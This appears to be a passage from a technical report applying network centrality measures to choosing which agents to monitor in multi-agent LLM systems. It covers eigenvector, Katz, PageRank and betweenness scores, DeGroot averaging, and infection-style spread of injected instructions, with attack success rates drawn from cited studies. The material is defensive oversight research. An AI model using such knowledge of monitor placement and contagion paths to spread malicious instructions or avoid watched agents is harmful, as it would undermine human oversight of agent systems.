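Eigenvector centrality cannot rank the agents in a one-way pipeline, because they all score zero. The first agent has no incoming links, so it scores zero and adds nothing to the second agent's score, and the same happens at each later step. Repeated multiplication also ends in zeros because every walk eventually runs out of links, and the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Many agent systems use this layout, including the software-writing chains described earlier.

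Bonacich and Lloyd found the same fault in data on marriages among elite families in fifteenth-century Florence, where a family gained status by receiving sons-in-law from high-status families. The Bischeri received a son-in-law from the Guadagni, who had received one from the Fioravanti. The Fioravanti had received no sons-in-law, so both the Guadagni and the Bischeri scored zero.

### Katz centrality, PageRank and HITS

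Katz (1953) had already proposed an index that reflects "who chooses as well as how many choose". In the version that Bonacich and Lloyd recommend for such networks, each agent starts with a score of 1 and adds a fraction *α* of its neighbours' scores:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = 1 + *α* Σ *x<sub>j</sub>*

The sum covers the agents that send to *i*, or those that *i* sends to, depending on the question. Longer walks count for less, because each extra link multiplies their contribution by *α*. The calculation works if *α* is below 1/*λ*, and as *α* approaches that limit, the ratios between the scores approach the ratios between the leading eigenvector's entries. With *α* at 0.4, the scores are 1 for the Fioravanti, 1.4 for the Guadagni and 1.56 for the Bischeri.

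The choice of *α* can reverse a ranking. Bonacich and Lloyd describe two members who feed a third, who feeds a fourth, who feeds a fifth. Using incoming links, the third member scores 1 + 2*α*, the fourth 1 + *α* + 2*α*², and the fifth 1 + *α* + *α*² + 2*α*³. The third ranks highest when *α* is below one half, and the fifth ranks highest when it is above. An operator who uses Katz centrality on a pipeline should therefore consider how much of one agent's output survives in the next agent's, and try more than one value of *α*.

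PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed for web search, is based on a reader who clicks links at random. With probability *p*, the reader jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web instead. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = *p*/*n* + (1 − *p*) Σ *r<sub>j</sub>*/*d<sub>j</sub>*

The sum covers the pages *j* that link to page *i*, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the number of links leaving page *j*, and *n* is the number of pages. Unlike Katz centrality, PageRank divides a page's score among its outgoing links, so a link from a page with few outgoing links is worth more. The random jumps keep the reader from getting stuck at dead ends and give every page a minimum score of *p*/*n*. However, an attacker can collect many of these minimums by creating false identities.

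Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* introduced a method now known as HITS, which gives each page two scores. A page has a high authority score if pages with high hub scores link to it, and a high hub score if it links to pages with high authority scores. The program updates the two scores in turn until they converge. The authority scores converge to the leading eigenvector of *M*<sup>T</sup>*M* and the hub scores to that of *MM*<sup>T</sup>, where the rows of *M* represent senders and *M*<sup>T</sup> is *M* with rows and columns exchanged. Kleinberg found that 20 rounds of updates were almost always enough to identify the top pages. The two scores suited the web because strong authorities on a subject often do not link to one another. Honda, for example, had no reason to link to Toyota's home page, but many pages about cars linked to both companies.

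The table shows these measures for the one-way company, with the top score in each column set to 1. The first three columns count outgoing links. Katz centrality uses an *α* of 0.25, and PageRank uses a *p* of 0.15 on a graph with every link reversed.

| Agent | Eigenvector | Katz | PageRank | HITS hub score | HITS authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
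| A, B, C (each) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| F | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| G, H (each) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Katz centrality and PageRank both give E and F positive scores, but Katz ranks F higher and PageRank ranks E higher. Under Katz centrality, F benefits from sending to two agents, and only a quarter of its score carries back to E. Under PageRank, 85% of F's score carries back, because E is the only agent that sends to F. HITS is a weaker fix here because it gives high scores to groups of senders that share the same receivers, as the research agents do, and F is the only agent that writes to G and H. In a pure pipeline, HITS avoids the collapse to zero, but starting from equal scores it ranks all the senders equally, so it doesn't help the operator choose between them.

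### Repeated averaging: when an eigenvector measures influence exactly

The measures so far are based on the idea that standing passes along links. In one model of how opinions change, an eigenvector gives each agent's exact influence. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) attributes the model to Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 applied standard results about random processes to social groups.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe it as follows. Each agent starts with a numerical belief, such as the probability that a supplier will deliver on time. In each round, every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears. The weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j* is *T<sub>ij</sub>*, and each agent's weights add up to 1. These weights form the trust matrix *T*, and the beliefs *p* change from one round to the next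 according to

*p*(*t*) = *Tp*(*t* − 1)

The agents reach a consensus from any starting beliefs if two conditions hold. Every agent must be able to influence every other, at least indirectly, and the lengths of the loops in the graph must have no common factor greater than 1. Two agents that each adopt the other's belief break the second condition and swap beliefs forever. A hub layout also breaks it if the hub listens only to the subagents and they listen only to the hub. The swapping stops if an agent gives some weight to its own previous belief. The eight-agent company meets both conditions, because it has loops of length two along each link and loops of length three among the research agents.

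Suppose the consensus is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, with weight *s<sub>i</sub>* on agent *i*, so that it equals *sp*. Running one round of averaging before the count starts changes the beliefs from *p* to *Tp*, but the group is still heading for the same consensus. Therefore *sp* = *sTp* for every possible *p*, which is only possible if

*s* = *sT*

A list that multiplies the matrix from the left in this way is called a left eigenvector, here with eigenvalue 1. For one agent, the equation is *s<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *T<sub>ji</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*, so an agent has influence if influential agents trust it. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) therefore calls the weights eigenvector centralities.

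This is the eigenvector of the trust matrix, however, and the adjacency matrix generally has a different one. Suppose each agent in the company trusts all its neighbours equally. The trust matrix is then the adjacency matrix with each row divided by that agent's degree. Golub and Jackson show that on an undirected graph, this makes influence proportional to degree. If each agent's influence is its degree divided by 20 (the sum of all degrees in the company), and it passes this on equally along its links, each link carries 1/20. Every agent then receives 1/20 per link, which equals the influence it started with.

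D's influence is therefore 4/20, or 0.20. A, B, C and F have 0.15 each, E has 0.10, and G and H have 0.05 each. If an attacker raised D's opening estimate by 50 percentage points, the final consensus would rise by 10 points. The same change to A's or F's estimate would raise the consensus by 7.5 points, and to E's by 5. A's eigenvector centrality, computed from the adjacency matrix, is six times F's, but here they have equal influence. An operator who knows that the agents average their estimates with equal trust can measure each agent's influence by counting its links.

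When trust is unequal, an agent's degree no longer determines its influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first of three agents listens equally to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Their influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The first agent has one listener and the second has two, but they are equally influential because the first agent's listener relies on it entirely.

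Golub and Jackson also show that for a large group of agents with independent, unbiased errors to reach the truth, the influence of the most influential agent must shrink towards zero as the group grows. A hub layout with equal trust never meets this condition. The hub has half of all the link ends, so its opening belief makes up half of the consensus however many subagents it has. Adding small, equal weights on the agents' own beliefs to stop the swapping does not change that share.

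All these results assume that every agent keeps listening. If an attacker controls G and makes it repeat one number forever, the rest of the company converges on that number, even though G's influence was only 0.05. G's position affects only how long this takes. The influence weights are therefore a good guide to the damage from a mistaken opening belief, but not from an agent that never changes its belief. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) looks for simple updating rules that let a group learn even when some members depart from the averaging rule.

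### Scores that pile up on a hub

Martin and colleagues object that eigenvector centrality can place most of its weight on one hub and its neighbours, an effect called localisation. The hub raises its neighbours' scores, and they raise the hub's. *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks* (2015) describes the result as circular, since the neighbours are central only because of the hub.

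Martin and colleagues studied the effect in a large random network whose members had an average of *c* links each, to which they added one hub with *d* links. The random part of the network has a leading eigenvalue of about *c* + 1, and the hub contributes another of about *d*/√(*d* − *c*). The hub's eigenvector takes over when its eigenvalue is the larger, which happens when

*d* > *c*(*c* + 1)

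If members average 10 links, the threshold is 110 links. In simulated networks of a million members, a hub with 70 links scored only modestly above the others, but one with 120 links dominated the scores. Above the threshold, the hub's share of the sum of squared scores is (*d* − 2*c*)/(2*d* − 2*c*), where *d* is the hub's number of links and *c* is the average number per member. For the hub with 120 links, that share is about 45%, regardless of the network's size. In a system of thousands of agents with a few channels each, one coordinator linked to hundreds of them would be well past the threshold.

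The localised score still correctly identifies the hub and its neighbours, so an operator with one monitor to place may lose little. But the remaining agents are hard to rank because their scores are so close to zero.

Martin and colleagues propose nonbacktracking centrality as a remedy. When an agent adds up its neighbours' scores, each neighbour's score leaves out the part that came from that agent, so a hub's score no longer returns directly to the hub. They measured concentration by scaling the scores so that their squares add up to 1, then adding up the fourth powers. The result is close to zero when a large network shares the score widely, and about 0.25 when one hub holds half of the squared total and its many neighbours hold the rest. In a network of 7,253 companies linked by ownership, nonbacktracking centrality reduced this figure from 0.2504 to 0.0161. In a network of 12,008 physicists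 linked by joint papers, the ordinary score was not concentrated to begin with, and both measures gave 0.0039. The new measure takes only slightly longer to compute.

Nonbacktracking centrality does not stop scores from concentrating on a clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) cites later work that found localisation in nonbacktracking measures on some networks. In the eight-agent company, the nonbacktracking scores are 1.00 for each of the four research agents, 0.50 for E, 0.25 for F and 0.13 for G and H. E and F score somewhat higher than they do on eigenvector centrality, but the research clique still scores highest. PageRank's minimum score may also help, since Martin and colleagues cite evidence that PageRank is relatively immune to localisation, although they had no theory to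 explain why.

### When weak partners confer power

Eigenvector centrality assumes that well-connected neighbours are an advantage. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) discusses experiments by Cook and colleagues in which such neighbours were a handicap. In one experiment, five people were linked in a line. Neighbours could agree on how to divide 24 points, but each person could make only one deal per round. The person in the middle was the most central by the usual measures, but the two people next to the middle earned the most. They averaged 15.43 points in deals with the people at the ends, who had no comparable alternative, and 13.97 in deals with the middle person.

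Bonacich's response was to generalise the measure so that neighbours' scores can count for or against an agent. Apart from a scale factor, the formula is

*c<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>*(1 + *βc<sub>j</sub>*)

When *β* is zero, the score is the agent's degree. When *β* is positive, links to high scorers count for more, and as *β* approaches 1/*λ*, the proportions between scores approach those of eigenvector centrality. When *β* is negative, links to low scorers count for more, and the scores predict the advantage of the people next to the middle in the trading experiment. The table shows the effect of *β* on scores in the original, undirected company, again with the top score set to 1.

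| Agent | *β* = −0.25 | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.25 | *β* close to 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (each) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| F | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| G, H (each) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

When *β* is −0.25, F ranks equal with D because G and H have no one else to deal with, while E is weak because both its partners have other options. At −0.3, F ranks above D.

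For most messages between AI agents, a positive *β* is better. D can send the same supplier report to both A and E, so informing one doesn't stop it from informing the other. Bonacich interprets a positive *β* as the probability that a recipient passes a message on to any given contact. The unscaled score is then the expected number of messages that one person sets off, directly or indirectly. With *β* at 0.25, that is about 17 messages for D, 14 for A and 8 for E. The objection does apply to agents that compete for something they cannot copy, such as a contract or a block of computing time, so an operator of a trading system should consider a negative *β*.

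*Choosing the ‘β’ Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* (Rodan, 2020) found that the choice of *β* makes little difference in dense networks with few chains and few members with only one link. It matters more in sparse networks with many such members, and agent systems with long chains or many single-purpose subagents are often like this. Bonacich warns that no value of *β* accounts for ties to people outside the network, differences in the quality of information, or differences in rights and duties.

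## Which measure fits which kind of flow

A centrality score is a good guide only if its formula matches the way things move through the network, as Bonacich's trading example illustrates. This is the second premise of the argument for watching central agents. Stephen Borgatti's *Centrality and network flow* (2005) develops the point by classifying flows according to their route and how each member passes them on.

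### Borgatti's classification

Borgatti distinguishes four kinds of route. The most restrictive is the shortest path. An ordinary path can be longer but never visits an agent twice, a trail can return to an agent but never uses a link twice, and a walk can repeat both agents and links. *Centrality measure based on continuous-time quantum walks and experimental realization* (2017) gives infections as an example of something that follows paths, gossip as an example for trails, and banknotes as an example for walks. Gossip fits a trail because a story may reach someone twice, but people seldom tell it to the same listener again.

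Flows also differ in how a sender passes something on. The sender can hand it over and no longer have it (a parcel), copy it to one neighbour at a time (a virus), or copy it to all neighbours at once (an e-mail broadcast). These examples come from *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013).

Betweenness assumes that senders pass things on without keeping a copy, and that these things take the shortest path. *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) points out that it also assumes equal traffic between every pair of members. Closeness suits things that take the shortest path. It also suits copying to all neighbours at once, because the copies take every route and the first to arrive has taken the shortest. Eigenvector centrality counts walks, with each neighbour receiving a full copy. *Rethinking Centrality*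 (Ghosh and Lerman, 2012) matches PageRank, which divides each page's score among its links, to things whose total stays fixed as they move, such as money.

According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, two basic questions about any flow are how often it passes through a member and how long it takes to reach that member. The table shows one or the other for each of four flows in the undirected eight-agent company.

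| Agent | Handed over by the shortest path: pairs it lies between | Handed to a random neighbour: share of visits | Copied to all neighbours: average rounds until first arrival | Copied to all neighbours again and again: copies received, relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 20% | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (each) | 0 | 15% | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| E | 12 | 10% | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| F | 11 | 15% | 2.00 | 0.15 |
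| G, H (each) | 0 | 5% | 2.86 | 0.05 |

The columns correspond to betweenness, degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality. D ranks first or joint first in all four, but E ranges from joint first to sixth.

Borgatti used simulations to compare the measures' predictions with how often and how soon different flows reached each member. According to Ghosh and Lerman's summary, a measure did better when its assumptions matched the flow. For example, things that took shortest paths passed most often through the members with the highest betweenness. Bockholt and Zweig report Borgatti's conclusion that degree, closeness and betweenness are appropriate only for flows that take shortest paths or go to all neighbours at once, and most flows of interest do neither.

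### How much a mismatch matters in real traffic

Bockholt and Zweig tested the assumptions on records of American air journeys, London public transport and two online games. In one game, players clicked links to move between Wikipedia articles and tried to reach a target article in as few clicks as possible. The shortest route from "Train" to "Apple" took three clicks, but none of the five players given that task found it. All five skipped "Scientific classification", which is on a shortest path, and went through "Food", which is not.

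They then recalculated betweenness from the routes people had actually taken and compared the new rankings with the standard ones. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.88 for flights and 0.79 for Wikipedia. It fell to 0.49 for London transport when the calculation included every station a train passed through. Individual members, including some near the top, often changed rank by a lot. The wrong measure may therefore be good enough for an operator who wants a rough division into central and peripheral agents, but one choosing three agents to monitor could easily choose the wrong ones.

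An operator with a log of past tasks can run a similar check. *Centralities for Networks with Consumable Resources* (2019) compares the ranking predicted by the formula (expected centrality) with the ranking from observed traffic (realised centrality). If the two disagree, the observed traffic is the better guide to where tasks go, at least until the work changes.

### Delegated tasks and summarised facts

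Delegation is close to the flow that betweenness describes, because a request usually has a known destination and one agent at a time is responsible for it. But delegation doesn't fit the assumption that all pairs of agents exchange equal traffic. Suppose the only tasks in the company are payments and e-mails that the four research agents request from G and H. Then only 8 of the 28 pairs of agents exchange tasks. E and F each lie between all 8 pairs and D lies between 6, so F moves from third place to joint first.

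The assumption fails more badly in a hub layout such as Anthropic's research tool. With four subagents, the lead agent has a betweenness of 6, one for each pair of subagents. But subagents do not delegate to one another, so no tasks travel between them. The lead agent matters because it creates the tasks, and betweenness does not measure that. It also divides a job among several subagents at once, as Cursor's planners do with workers, so one bad plan can produce many bad tasks. The number of agents it delegates to is a better measure of that risk.

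When agents summarise a fact at each step, as in a chain that writes software, the fact moves by copying. Each agent keeps its own version and sends a new one to the next. In a one-way chain of five agents, the betweenness scores are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the middle agent ranks first. Yet a mistake by the first agent, which scores 0, can reach all the others.

Katz centrality with outgoing links fits this case better, with *α* as the chance that a detail survives each transfer. If *α* is 0.8, the agents' scores from first to last are 3.4, 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 1. Each score is the expected number of agents that will hold a detail introduced at that point, including the agent that introduced it. A detail from the first agent reaches the last with a probability of 0.41. The assumption that one value of *α* applies to every agent and every detail is questionable, because a summariser might keep a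 supplier's price every time but drop the warning that the price is out of date. Omissions also need separate treatment, since any intermediate agent can lose a fact the last one needs.

### Opinions in a debate

In a debate, agents copy their answers to every listener, and an argument can return to the agent that first made it. In the systems that Zhou and colleagues study, each agent receives the question and its neighbours' responses, then answers, and this repeats over several rounds. Information follows a walk and is copied to all listeners at once, so eigenvector centrality is a better starting point than betweenness. If the agents average numerical estimates, as in DeGroot's model, the eigenvector of the trust matrix gives their exact influence.

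In many debates, though, agents choose between distinct answers and may follow a majority. A stubborn G eventually wins over a company that averages its estimates. If each agent instead changes its answer only when most of its neighbours disagree with it, G cannot convert F while E and H hold to F's answer, so G converts no one. Any centrality score based only on links is the same in both cases.

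### Instructions that spread like an infection

An attacker can write an instruction that makes an agent misbehave and repeat the instruction to others. The instruction spreads by copying and can reinfect an agent that has recovered, so it resembles an infection without lasting immunity. Zhou and colleagues tested a defence that deals with the original attackers but not the agents they converted. Compared with a defence that dealt with both groups, the attack success rate by the third round was 11% higher for attacks through agents' memories and 30% higher for attacks through their tools.

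Ghosh and Lerman describe a standard model of this kind of spread. In each round, an infected agent infects a given neighbour with probability *μ* and recovers with probability *δ*. While infections are rare, the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that agent *i* is infected follows approximately

*p<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = (1 − *δ*)*p<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − 1) + *μ* Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − 1)

The first term covers an agent that was already infected and has not recovered, and the second covers new infections from neighbours. This is repeated multiplication by a matrix, so the probabilities settle into the proportions of the leading eigenvector. The sum over neighbours then equals *λ* times the agent's own value, and each round multiplies every probability by 1 − *δ* + *μλ*. That factor is greater than 1, and the infection grows, when

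*μ*/*δ* > 1/*λ*

In the company, *λ* is about 3.10, so the threshold is 0.32. If an infected agent has a 0.5 probability of recovering in each round, an instruction can spread widely once each channel transmits it with a probability above 0.16. Using the company's average of 2.5 links instead of *λ* would put the threshold at 0.40, which is too high because infections persist in the best-connected part of a network. Ghosh and Lerman found a larger gap on the news-sharing site Digg, where simulated infections spread widely at rates much lower than the threshold of one sixth implied by the average of about six links.

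The threshold also shows which agents sustain an outbreak. Removing D would raise it from 0.32 to 0.50, while removing A would raise it to 0.44. Removing E would raise it only to 0.33, and removing F would hardly change it. Eigenvector centrality ranks the agents in the same order, with A, whose betweenness is zero, well ahead of E. However, removing E or F would stop an instruction that starts among the research agents from reaching G and triggering a payment. Eigenvector centrality therefore suits an operator who wants to stop an outbreak from sustaining itself, while betweenness suits one who wants to keep it out of a particular part of the network.

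### When eigenvector centrality predicts the spread

The right measure depends on how long information spreads, as well as on the threshold. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2014) uses diffusion centrality, the expected total number of times that members hear news from a given source within *T* rounds. Each member who hears the news passes it to each neighbour with probability *q*. With one round, diffusion centrality ranks members in the same order as degree. As *T* grows without limit, it approaches Katz centrality if *q* is below 1/*λ* and eigenvector centrality if *q* is above it.

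If *q* is 0.5 in the company, news from A or F produces an expected 1.5 hearings in the first round, and news from E produces 1. After two rounds, the expected totals are 4.0 for A, 2.75 for E and 2.5 for F. Degree is therefore a better guide for a task that ends after one exchange, while eigenvector centrality is better for a long discussion. The approximation behind eigenvector centrality becomes inaccurate once most agents are infected, because an agent cannot be infected twice.

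In real networks, matching the measure to the flow only sometimes helps. Ghosh and Lerman compared how well PageRank and alpha-centrality, a relative of Katz centrality that models flow as copying, predicted influence on Digg and Twitter. On Digg, alpha-centrality was better at most settings at predicting how many followers would share a user's stories. On Twitter, PageRank was better over much of the range of settings, and neither measure usefully predicted the total number of people who would share a post.

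Banerjee and colleagues also ran an experiment in 213 Indian villages. They told a few households in each village that anyone who called a certain number could win a mobile phone, and counted the calls. Villages averaged 11.7 calls when villagers had named the households as good at spreading news, 8.1 when the households were chosen at random, and 6.9 when they belonged to respected elders. News spread further when at least one of the first households had high diffusion centrality, but accounting for diffusion centrality barely reduced the advantage of the named households. Villagers may have known whom others listen to as well as who is central, although errors in the network data could have produced the same result.

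### Contagion models for language-model agents

The standard model gives every channel the same chance of transmission, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that nobody doubts what they hear. Language models rewrite, omit and reject messages, so the chance of transmission depends on the content and the receiver. Zhou and colleagues tested attacks on random networks with no defence. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, misleading prompts succeeded 59% of the time on common-sense questions and 18% on school mathematics. Attacks through tools succeeded 68% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 14% with Qwen3-235B. But misleading prompts on common-sense questions succeeded 79% of the time with Qwen3-235B, so neither model was safer overall.

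Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, build rejection into a model of how one false claim spreads. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be repeating it, or may have rejected it. A rejection can wear off if the correction is no longer available to the agent. In the simplest version, the claim can take off when

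*qτλ* > 1

Here *q* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and *τ* is the expected number of times a spreader exposes each neighbour before someone corrects it. The leading eigenvalue *λ* plays the same role as before. In the full version, each pair of agents has its own exposure rate and each agent has its own rejection rate, so the eigenvalue depends on those rates and not only on the links. Niu and colleagues also cite *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), which estimates from data how strongly agents pass on preferences about what counts as a good answer.

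Their most important change concerns how much each agent sends. If every spreader has a fixed amount of exposure *b* to divide among its neighbours, the condition becomes *qb* > 1, which doesn't depend on the shape of the network. The eigenvector also changes, so that on an undirected graph early infections are proportional to degree, by the same arithmetic as in DeGroot's model with equal trust. A and F would be equally likely to catch the claim. An operator therefore needs to know whether an agent with more channels sends more in total or less along each one.

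When each link carries a fixed amount, Niu and colleagues find a trade-off between accuracy and contagion. If each agent's private information is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. With *τ* at 0.12 and *q* at one third, a 32-agent network stays below the threshold if every agent has the same number of links, up to 24. With *q* at two thirds, the limit is 12, so no such network meets both requirements. Real agents often share training data and make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of extra neighbours.

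They ran 21,000 simulations of 32-agent networks. With a fixed amount of exposure per link and *q* at two thirds, the share of runs in which the claim spread to at least seven agents rose from 27% when each agent had 16 links to 58% when each had 30. With a fixed amount of exposure per sender, this share still varied between 16% and 28%, although the threshold formula gave every network the same value. The formula describes average early growth, but chance and network shape also affect how far a claim spreads in a small group.

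Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on the model grok-4.3 with 36 fictional questions. They planted a false answer in one agent and gave each agent two, four or five neighbours. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 immediate neighbours accepted the answer, which is one third of those exposed in each case. That fraction followed from the design, in which each message had a stated reliability of 80% and the agents' own sources had six different reliabilities, two of them below 80%. The model followed these figures in all 420 decisions, adopting the false answer only when the agent's own source was less reliable. The test confirms that more channels create more exposures, but it does not measure how readily agents believe ordinary errors.

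Neither test can show whether central agents catch or spread a claim more than others. In every network Niu and colleagues used, all agents had the same number of links and equivalent positions, so they had identical centrality scores.

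## How far the measures agree with one another

If two measures rank agents in nearly the same order, an operator can use whichever is easier to compute. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they show no such pattern, and −1 when one falls as the other rises. The Pearson version compares the scores themselves, and the Spearman version compares only their ranks.

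In the eight-agent company, the Pearson correlation is 0.81 between degree and eigenvector centrality, 0.39 between degree and betweenness, and −0.05 between betweenness and eigenvector centrality. An operator choosing three agents by betweenness would pick D, E and F. If the operator used eigenvector centrality instead, two of the research agents would replace E and F.

### Correlations in human and other networks

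Valente and colleagues (2008) compared four common measures, in symmetric and directed versions, across 58 social networks. According to *A systematic survey of centrality measures for protein-protein interaction networks*, they found that the measures followed distinct trends and that the correlations among them depended on how researchers had collected the data.

*Identifying Node Role in Social Network Based on Multiple Indicators* reports correlations of 0.87 between degree and eigenvector centrality, 0.77 between degree and betweenness, and 0.61 between betweenness and eigenvector centrality. These correlations are higher than those in the company but rank in the same order. The last two varied by about 0.2 either way. In three standard kinds of computer-generated network, degree and betweenness correlated at 0.92 or 0.93, so tests on artificial networks may make the measures look more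 interchangeable than they are.

*Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks* (Oldham and colleagues, 2019) reports the broadest comparison, with Spearman correlations among 17 measures in 212 networks. Most correlations were high and positive, but the pattern differed considerably from one network to another. Whether a network was social, biological or technological did not clearly explain the differences. An operator therefore has little reason to assume that a correlation found in a network of school friends, or even in another agent system, will hold in their own system.

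### Why the correlation depends on the graph

Schoch, Valente and Brandes (2017), in *Correlations among centrality indices and a class of uniquely ranked graphs*, argue that a high correlation may reflect the network's structure more than any similarity between the measures. Their argument starts from pairs of agents that every standard measure has to rank the same way. If agent B is linked to all of agent A's neighbours, apart from B itself, no standard measure ranks B below A, because B is at least as well connected.

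In the company, E never ranks below G, because G's only neighbour, F, is also linked to E. The same reasoning settles 11 of the 28 pairs of agents. It does not settle the other 17, which include A and E, because each agent in the pair has a neighbour that the other lacks. Degree and betweenness rank A and E differently.

In a star, the rule determines the order of every pair of agents, so the hub comes first and the outer agents tie, whichever measure the operator uses. Schoch and colleagues studied the wider family of graphs with this property, called threshold graphs. The closer a real network is to a threshold graph, the more the measures agree, even though they describe different things. Data from such a network, like the data from Leavitt's wheel, cannot show which measure explains an agent's influence.

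Two measures can correlate highly overall and still disagree about the few agents an operator would watch. Suppose two measures rank 100 agents identically, except that the top ten on each list are ranked 11th to 20th, in the same order, on the other. The Spearman correlation is still 0.988, although the two top tens have no agents in common. With 1,000 agents and the same swap, it rises to 0.99999.

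*Critical node detection in temporal social networks* (2025) studied contacts in a school, a hospital, a workplace and at a conference, and concluded from correlations that there is "no gain" in using betweenness and closeness together. That conclusion is too strong. The two measures may well rank most people in those networks similarly, but an operator needs to compare the top of each list directly.

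### Two graphs from the same forum

Much of the public data on how AI agents connect comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents publish posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. Humans are meant only to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) builds two graphs from 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments written by 15,083 accounts in the forum's first twelve days.

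The first graph links any two agents that posted in the same submolt. It has 10,191 agents and about 32 million links, or 62% of all possible pairs, largely because so many agents posted in one general-purpose submolt. To reduce the effect of large submolts, Price and colleagues weighted the links. Each shared submolt with *k* posters adds 1/(*k* − 1) to a link's weight, so sharing a submolt of five adds far more than sharing one of 5,000. They then filtered the graph and calculated degree and betweenness on what was left, without the weights. They describe the filter both as keeping the links with the highest weights and as keeping only agents that posted in at least two submolts, which could produce different rankings.

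The top ten by degree and the top ten by betweenness had four names in common. A few missing posts could reorder the degree list, because its scores range only from 0.980 to 1.000 of the maximum. Betweenness separates the agents more clearly. CooperK_bot, ranked first, scored twice as much as the second agent and more than five times as much as the third, but neither of the top two made the degree list. One reason the lists differ is that 88% of the agents each posted in only one submolt. All of such an agent's neighbours are linked to one another, so before filtering its betweenness is zero however many neighbours it has.

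The second graph has a directed link from each commenter to the author of the post. It covers 14,067 accounts and 109,032 links, and only about 1% of the links run both ways. Price and colleagues calculated PageRank and the two HITS scores, hub and authority, for this graph. PageRank had a correlation of 0.798 with in-degree. No account was in both the top twenty by hub score and the top twenty by authority score, because the accounts that commented widely were rarely the ones that attracted comments. In a network of human students, by contrast, *A methodology and theoretical taxonomy for centrality measures* (2020) found a correlation of 0.86 between the hub and authority scores.

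Price and colleagues used different measures on each graph, so their results do not show how far betweenness and PageRank agree on the same links. But they show how much the choice of graph can matter. Together, the top tens for degree and betweenness contain 16 agents, none of which appears in the top twenty for PageRank. FiverrClawOfficial wrote 2,480 comments but no posts, so it is missing from the first graph, along with nearly 4,900 other accounts that only commented.

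The first graph is also weak evidence of how information flows, since two linked agents may never have read each other's posts. Price and colleagues suggest that the two agents with the highest betweenness carry information between communities. Confirming this would require evidence that these agents repeat in one submolt what they read in another.

The second graph records actual exchanges, but it is incomplete. Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so the missing links belong mainly to the most popular authors, whose scores matter most. Price and colleagues also could not verify which accounts were AI agents. A security company had found a flaw in the site, and reporting on it implied that the site had weak or no checks on whether a person was operating an account. About 46% of accounts acted only once, and half were active for less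 than two and a half minutes.

### Several measures on one graph

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, make the comparison that Price and colleagues' design does not allow. They combined comments and replies from Moltbook's first week into one directed graph of 22,021 agents and 209,504 links, then calculated several measures on it. The table shows how these measures correlate and how many names appear in both of the published top-fifteen lists.

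| Measures | Pearson | Spearman | Names in both top fifteens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree and betweenness | 0.875 | 0.897 | 9 |
| In-degree and betweenness | 0.410 | 0.599 | 5 |
| In-degree and out-degree | 0.211 | 0.422 | 2 |

Out-degree and betweenness had a rank correlation of almost 0.9, but an operator choosing fifteen agents by out-degree instead of betweenness would pick six different ones. PageRank and in-degree agreed more closely, with eight agents in common in their top tens.

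Betweenness on this graph seems to reflect mainly how widely an account comments. FinallyOffline, which ranked first on both betweenness and out-degree, had commented on or replied to 16,766 agents, about three-quarters of the network. Any agent that wrote to FinallyOffline was therefore within two steps of most of the others. But such a path carries information only if FinallyOffline's comments reflect what other agents had told it, and an account that comments on that scale may be posting much the same thing everywhere.

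The choice of measure also depends on the direction of harm. A malicious comment acts on the post's author, while a malicious post acts on the agents that read it, some of which then comment. An account called SelfOrigin received comments or replies from 752 agents but wrote to only two, so it would be a good choice for an operator worried about malicious posts but a poor one if the worry were malicious comments. Betweenness cannot separate the two cases, because reversing every link leaves it unchanged, but in-degree, out-degree and PageRank can.

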